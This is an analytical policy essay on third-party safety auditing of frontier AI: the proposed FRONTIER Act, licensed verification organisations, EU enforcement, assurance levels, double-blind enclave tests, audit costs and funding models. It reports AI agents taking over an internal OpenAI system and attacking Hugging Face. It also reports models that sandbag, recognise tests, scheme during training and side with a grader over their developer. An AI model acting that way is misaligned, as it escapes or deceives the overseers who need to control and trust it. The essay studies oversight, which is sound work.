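The standard an IVO must apply is loose. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits a year and had a 5 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so on a simple reading the safeguards would pass. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while people who had never used the model might suffer the damage. Experts at testing models also have no special skill in estimating the models' economic value.

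The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers harm caused by help with weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, or a model's escape from human control. It would not cover biased hiring software.

### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

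If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but wouldn't have to. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewals would require new findings. Anyone who violated an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison.

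Developers would also have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", including any loss of control of a frontier model. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI system, which staff found on 5 July, would arguably have qualified. If the bill had been law, the government might have heard about the takeover before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

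The rules on emergency orders would protect developers too. Under the bill, a company in Anthropic's position in the Fable 5 dispute could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order and share all the information behind it. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But these rules might not cover an order based on a different national security concern, and courts generally couldn't review an order while it was provisional.

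### What the public would see

The company would publish each IVO report within 30 days, after removing trade secrets and anything that could endanger security or public safety. It would have to describe and justify what it removed. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad, but the bill gives no such right to the public or the IVO.

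The bill also exempts IVO reports and their supporting material from freedom of information requests. Outsiders used such requests to obtain the chlorpyrifos study, FDA's doubts about soy leghemoglobin and many of the Tamiflu files. Some AI records would be more dangerous to release than those documents, but American law already lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets. A blanket exemption would also cover reports that were merely embarrassing.

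### Overriding the states

The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would therefore stop states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws this clause targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

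California's two new laws might largely survive, because they regulate auditors and don't require developers to do anything. But California could not later make its voluntary assessments of catastrophic risk mandatory.

A single set of rules would save companies work and let auditors use one method across the country. But the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange the first compliance audit. IVO assessments could start later still, because very large developers would have until a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to do the work. If no qualified organisation applied, the assessments could be delayed indefinitely. Delaying the ban on state rules until the federal ones applied would avoid a period with neither in force.

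### Testing by the US government

The US government already tests some models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. CAISI can't require developers to take part.

CAISI has also tested models that anyone can download. In 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse than leading American models and were easier to misuse. These findings may well be right, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so Chinese developers have some reason to want someone else to check them.

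In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on testing AI models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to selected partners. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

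There are good reasons to keep a hacking test partly secret. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the Defense Department for money, so they would be less independent of the government, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers.

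### The European Union's code and enforcement powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The requirement for an outside evaluator comes from a code of practice published in July 2025, not from the Act. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

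Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies less reason to offer terms that good evaluators would accept.

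The company chooses the evaluators, and the results go to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

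A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can respond by evaluating the model, but doesn't have to. The panel gives people outside the companies and the government a recognised way to report a danger, which independent researchers in the United States lack.

The EU has stronger powers than California and, unlike Congress, has already put them into law. The AI Act is weakest on models that a company never releases, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly cover internal use.

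### Private assessors and a government laboratory

Supporters of IVOs argue that private bodies can hire experts more easily than the government and change their tests without waiting for new legislation. Competition between IVOs might also produce better tests, as rival laboratories look for failures that others missed. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wanted standards from independent experts who can "nimbly adapt to evolving technology", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Fathom, the group that campaigns for government-licensed private testers, sponsored the bill.

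The argument about expertise is the strongest of these. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, and a government AI laboratory would have to recruit from companies that pay far more. The argument about speed is also reasonable, and the FRONTIER Act would revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete.

Competition between IVOs could raise standards or lower them. An IVO that depends on developers for business may compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The bill would revoke the licence of an IVO that approved inadequate safeguards, but the government might not notice for years. If poor safeguards gave a developer a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe in the first five years. Smaller failures would give some warning, but only if someone looked for them.

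Assessors also disagree about what a good test is. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules, but there is no agreed set of results that shows an AI model is safe. BSA reasonably calls a framework premature, but waiting wouldn't produce the missing methods. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn was to build a trial system and gather evidence. Connecticut has chosen a pilot for IVOs, which could provide such evidence if it tested whether IVOs find known faults and published the results. Only counting how many companies passed would be less useful.

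Anthropic has since asked for more than a trial. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted a regulator to be able to block models that failed, and gave the FAA as an example. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas neither California's IVOs nor CAISI can refuse to certify an AI model. But the FAA is an odd example of independence, since it delegates so much to Boeing.

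There may also be too few qualified assessors, especially if they must be strictly independent of the industry. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work, such as tests for biological weapons, but the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. Congress's auditors would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence. Compulsory assessments would probably attract new firms, but some might be no better than the cheap audit firms in Gujarat.

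Even a careful assessment could protect a company more than the public if customers and courts treated it as proof of safety. California removed the worst version of this problem by dropping the presumption of reasonable care. The FRONTIER Act would give developers no immunity but would protect IVOs. A person harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work if missing one danger could bankrupt it. But immunity for ordinary carelessness goes too far because it removes one of the few penalties an IVO would face for doing the job badly. A cap on damages would be a better compromise.

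A government laboratory has no clients to please, can work with classified information, and may have legal power to demand records. But it answers to politicians, who may want to help a favored domestic company or punish one that has offended them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private IVOs would assess the companies, and the government would license the IVOs and decide whether to stop a model. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the text seems to allow a different IVO to carry it out. This could work like the repeat readings in Gujarat if a second IVO were available.

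## Proposals for the access, funding and choice of AI auditors

The FRONTIER Act would leave each developer to hire its own assessor. Under other proposals, a common fund, an insurer or a national standards body would choose the assessor. Any of these arrangements could still fail if the assessor is given too little access.

### Auditing a company as well as its models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would use confidential information and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

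Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. Several of the 47 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably gain work if the plan succeeded.

Their main argument is that an accurate audit of one model can give a wrong picture of the company. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may examine the best-behaved one. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype, so an audit of OpenAI's products would have missed it. A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around it, so a result from one set-up is weak evidence about another.

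An AI system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm as an agent that takes many steps with outside tools. If a company protects its public service well but its stored models badly, a thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine computing hardware and management. An auditor would ask who decides on releases, how staff respond to incidents, and whether they cut corners.

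### Four levels of assurance

The plan grades audits by how much a reader can rely on their conclusions, not by how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), or limited assurance, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and see a few internal documents. Such an audit should catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and would not detect an undisclosed model or a deliberate lie.

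AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers more of the company. The auditor gets partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computers. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, though not sophisticated fraud or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample.

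An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit lasts several years. Auditors have full access to every model and to internal messages about safety, and they may examine any system or decision. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay them. They should detect most concealment, unless the company has compromised the monitoring itself.

At AAL-4 (very high assurance), auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams watch continuously and make unannounced inspections. They take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues have in mind cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither government would take the other's word.

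They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They say the most advanced developers should soon reach AAL-2. These could be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system within three months of the best then available. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment in methods that did not yet exist.

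METR's arrangement with Anthropic already has some features of AAL-3, since it is ongoing and METR takes no fee. But METR has no legal right to continue the arrangement or to see whatever it asks for.

Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not count the recommended minimum, AAL-1, as an audit because the engagement is so short. A company that advertised a "passed" AAL-1 audit could easily give customers too much confidence, so the level should appear wherever the result does.

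### What each kind of access can reveal

An auditor can prove that a model will do something dangerous by querying it. A refusal proves much less, because the model may still have the ability. Auditors therefore also need a version with few safeguards, to see what could happen if the safeguards failed. Retraining a model can reveal further abilities that prompting misses.

Access to a model's internals lets an auditor look for signs that the model has recognised a test or is deliberately underperforming. The probabilities it assigns to possible words can also show that it came close to giving a dangerous answer.

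Apollo Research wants assessors to examine the training run as well. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo thinks a model may begin to scheme partway through training and then either learn to hide it or stop before anyone tests the final version. Apollo proposes three tiers of access. Assessors would first test intermediate versions of the model, then read the training data and the model's attempts at its training tasks, and finally review how the developer responded to each warning sign.

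Apollo has tried the first tier on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version followed the automated grader over the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier one. This is only one scenario, and Apollo had given the models extra training for the experiment, but the results show that versions from the same run can differ widely, which testing only the final model can't reveal.

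Auditors can learn different things from documents and staff interviews. Records of computer use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Release checklists and decision logs show whether staff followed the rules, and interviews show how they made decisions when the rules were unclear. An auditor could have learned from a log that OpenAI's on-call staff let the June alert pass, but would probably have had to ask them why.

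A company can also withhold records. At the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to sample logs at random and compare computer use with the company's declared list of models. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### A trial that kept both sides' secrets

Developers reasonably worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Auditors can take some long-established precautions, such as working on the company's premises or on its monitored laptops and signing agreements that make them liable for leaks. Companies negotiating a merger often let a separate "clean team" read confidential files, and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An audit firm can also split the work so that no one person sees everything.

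These precautions don't protect the auditor's secrets. If an auditor sends private questions to a closed model, the developer receives them and could train on them, even by accident. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never hand over their best models.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a trial of a way round this. They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The procedure works like this:

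1. One party rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip produces a signed code that identifies the software running inside. Each party checks that it matches the software they agreed on. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, so it is very hard to forge.
3. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, both encrypted.
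4. Both parties approve the code, and the enclave runs the test.
5. The results go to the tester, and the enclave shuts down.

Each party's code may contain trade secrets, so the design lets a party black out sections that use only approved operations that can't send data out. The tester can then accept the code without reading those sections.

In the summer of 2026, AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model then about a year old. The questions came from the unpublished part of a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an AI testing consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. Encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing needed, but the legal agreements and code review took far more effort. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI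 model* explains that a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only public material, so neither side risked revealing a real secret.

The 2026 trial fell short of its design in two ways, according to MINT Research. Some of Google's code was too complicated to rewrite using approved operations, so AVERI accepted parts that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chipmaker collude, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Running the test on another company's cloud would be more convincing, but Google would have to trust the encryption enough to put its model there.

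AVERI graded its own test and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but learned nothing about Gemini.

The method is still an advance for private tests, especially in hacking and biology, where the questions themselves may be dangerous. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect it to matter most for such sensitive tests and for government testers. But it does not show how the company manages risk. The tester also needs proof that the uploaded model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the two models' statistical signatures.

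### What a year of testing might cost

Brundage and colleagues offer loose estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. With those figures, it is possible to make a rough estimate for one leading developer. It rests on these assumptions:

- The developer releases four major models a year, and each gets an AAL-1 audit at $450,000, the middle of the range.
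- The company as a whole gets one AAL-2 audit a year at $1.5 million.
- A second team repeats a fifth of the work, the same share as in Gujarat, at the same rates.
- Each of the five audits uses $400,000 worth of AI models, the amount METR received free from OpenAI for its August inquiry, on top of the auditors' fees.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of new models | 4 × $450,000 | $1.80 million |
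| Audit of the company | 1 × $1.5 million | $1.50 million |
| Repeat work by a second team | 20% of $3.30 million | $0.66 million |
| Use of AI models | 5 × $400,000 | $2.00 million |
| **Total** | | **$5.96 million** |

The total falls to about $2.6 million with the lowest published fees, if those fees already cover the use of AI models. It rises to about $8.5 million with AAL-1 audits at $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $3 million. None of these totals includes the developer's staff time or laboratory trials with human volunteers, which could add a lot.

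The leading developers could easily afford six million dollars. That is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly AI spending of the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and about a sixth of Oostrom's figure for the average cost of one late-stage drug trial.

Finding people to do the audits would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialised organisations testing frontier AI for safety.

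### Who chooses and who pays

In principle, the same $6 million could pass through any of four arrangements.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Where the money goes | Who gains from a lenient result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing IVOs | The developer, from a licensed list | From the developer to the IVO | The developer, and an IVO that wants another contract |
| Common fund | The fund | From developers to the fund, then to the assessor | The developer, and a fund that fears losing contributions |
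| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | From the developer to the insurer, which pays the assessor and any victims | The developer, and an insurer seeking customers, until claims arrive |
| Standards body | The body | From developers to the body, then to its staff and outside auditors | The developers, especially if they influence the tests |

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to move away from having companies pay their own auditors, and hoped for progress by the end of 2026. They don't recommend a replacement, because there is little evidence about which would work best. Brundage's co-authors include Dean Ball, who has argued for private certifiers, and Gabriel Weil and Cristian Trout, who favour insurance.

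### IVOs competing for clients

The idea behind IVOs comes from *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023). They proposed that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. The government would decide what results it wanted and license the regulators, which would compete to find the best way of achieving those results. In the published version, Hadfield and Clark (2026) present this as an answer to two problems: legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough, and letting the industry write them leaves decisions about values to people whom voters can't remove.

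*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification that would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

One objection is that a developer will hire whichever IVO it expects to be lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Legal protection for certified companies makes the problem worse because it gives them a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

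Advocates reply that the government can take away a bad IVO's licence. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* says this power separates accredited oversight from self-regulation. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient IVOs would have little need for them.

Weil's answer is too strong. Checking a sample of someone's work takes far fewer people than doing all of it, and Gujarat's auditors became much more honest when a second team repeated a fifth of their readings as part of a wider reform. But the government would still need some first-rate testers of its own. It would also have to revoke licences sometimes, or the threat of losing one would not deter auditors.

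An article in the Washington Examiner adds that adequate tests don't exist yet, and that a market for IVOs would attract the money and talent to invent them. This is a good reason to have several IVOs, but not to let developers choose between them. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. A licensing agency could assign the IVOs instead. To keep some of the benefits of competition, it could give more work to those that found problems others had missed.

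### A common assessment fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could provide the initial funding. The plan resembles the fee schemes for pesticide studies and drug trials.

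Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The proposal estimates this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company in 2025. Even the lower figure would cover the estimated $6 million cost and leave money for laboratory trials or for assessing smaller developers. Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, though, because a developer that rents its computers would pay much less than one that buys them.

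If developers paid into a shared fund, an assessor would no longer depend on one developer for its next contract. But if contributions are voluntary, a company could stop paying after a harsh report. The companies also share an interest in avoiding reports that alarm the public about AI in general. And the fund may have no power to make a developer give assessors access.

Koivula and Tlaie partly anticipate this. They want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, penalties for companies that retaliate, and a limit on how long an assessor works with one company. But a nonprofit would struggle to punish its own donors. It would be better to require companies by law to pay into the fund and to give assessors a legal right of access. The fund would then be closer to a public agency, and the companies would lose most of their power over it.

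### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance for harm they cause to others. The insurer would hire experts to examine the developer, charge more for higher risks, and require the developer to fix problems as a condition of cover. If the insurer underestimated the risk, it would have to pay the resulting claims.

Insurers have supported independent product testing before. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of electrical and other products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in the United States. But car insurers pay claims constantly, so they soon learn if a rating has misled them, while AI insurers would have far fewer claims to learn from.

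Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and the biggest developers would buy cover from insurance subsidiaries they own. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, for named catastrophic risks and with a limit of at least $2 billion, and would bar them from using their own subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but says the company did not pay for the research.

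Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to cover up to several hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Cover of $300 million would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year, three to five times the estimated cost of testing. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual, an insurer they owned together, as nuclear plant operators did. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurers to share the risk.

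In a mutual insurer, each developer would want leniency for itself but strictness for its rivals, whose accidents it would help pay for. A single insurer for the whole industry would also have more reason to fund safety research. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood benefits from the lower risk to every house.

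The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to price insurance against a rare catastrophe. A decade would pass without one 99 percent of the time if the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, and 90 percent of the time if it were 1 in 100. The fair premium differs tenfold between the two, but ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help an insurer tell which is right. Insurers are trying to reduce their exposure even to ordinary harms. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

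Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before having any record of losses. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover. They can charge more when a developer is hard to examine, which would reward developers for allowing more scrutiny.

Correctly priced insurance would not solve the whole problem, however, because the insurer's loss is capped. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and has $2 billion of cover. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $2 million. If the developer spent $50 million a year on precautions that halved the risk, the expected damage would fall by $500 million a year. The insurer's expected payments would fall by just $1 million, so it could offer a discount of only about that much, far less than the precautions cost.

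Weil accepts that insurance can't deal with the most extreme risks alone, and wants public oversight of them to continue. Another proposal is for developers to share the bill for a catastrophe that any one of them caused, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues would encourage them to monitor one another. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, in AI Frontiers, suggests that developers issue bonds whose buyers lose their money if a defined catastrophe happens. The bonds' price would give the public a running estimate of the risk, but investors would be guessing from the same limited evidence as insurers.

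Weil's best point is that many precautions work against both small and large harms. Stronger containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and would also make a much worse escape less likely. This overlap doesn't help with dangers that aren't preceded by smaller incidents, such as a model that helps one person start an epidemic.

Insurance also depends on how courts assign liability. If a developer is liable only when it falls below the industry's usual standard of care, a single insurer for the whole industry may prefer to keep that standard low. Trout therefore wants developers to be liable for the damage they cause whether or not they were careless. Insurers also have no reason of their own to publish what they learn, so Weil would require them to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

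### The standards body proposed by Hassabis

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

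In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says that industry would probably have to provide most of the proposed body's funding, because the body would need expensive experts and computers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

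Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues report that within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

This proposal would eventually give the tester the most power of the four, since failing a test would keep a model off the American market. Developers also couldn't choose a more lenient tester.

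The largest developers could capture the testing body that Hassabis proposes. They would supply most of the money and probably many of the experts, and he would have them help design the first tests. They could use that influence to make the tests easy, or to make them expensive, which would hurt smaller rivals and developers who give their models away. Microsoft, which would probably have models to submit, was quick to support the plan. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division endorsed it. Their support may be sincere, but it also suggests that Microsoft doesn't expect a hostile regulator, which companies seldom welcome.

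Under Hassabis's proposal, federal agencies would oversee the testing body, models below the frontier would be exempt, and the body would eventually write secret tests without the developers' help. These safeguards would be stronger if the law fixed each company's payment, gave independent members a majority on the board, and required the body to publish its reasons for passing a model. The FDA also gets nearly half its money from industry, but its officials answer to the government and have the legal power to refuse to approve a drug.

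A 30-day review would last about as long as a short AAL-1 audit and have many of the same blind spots. It would also happen only before a release, so it would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.
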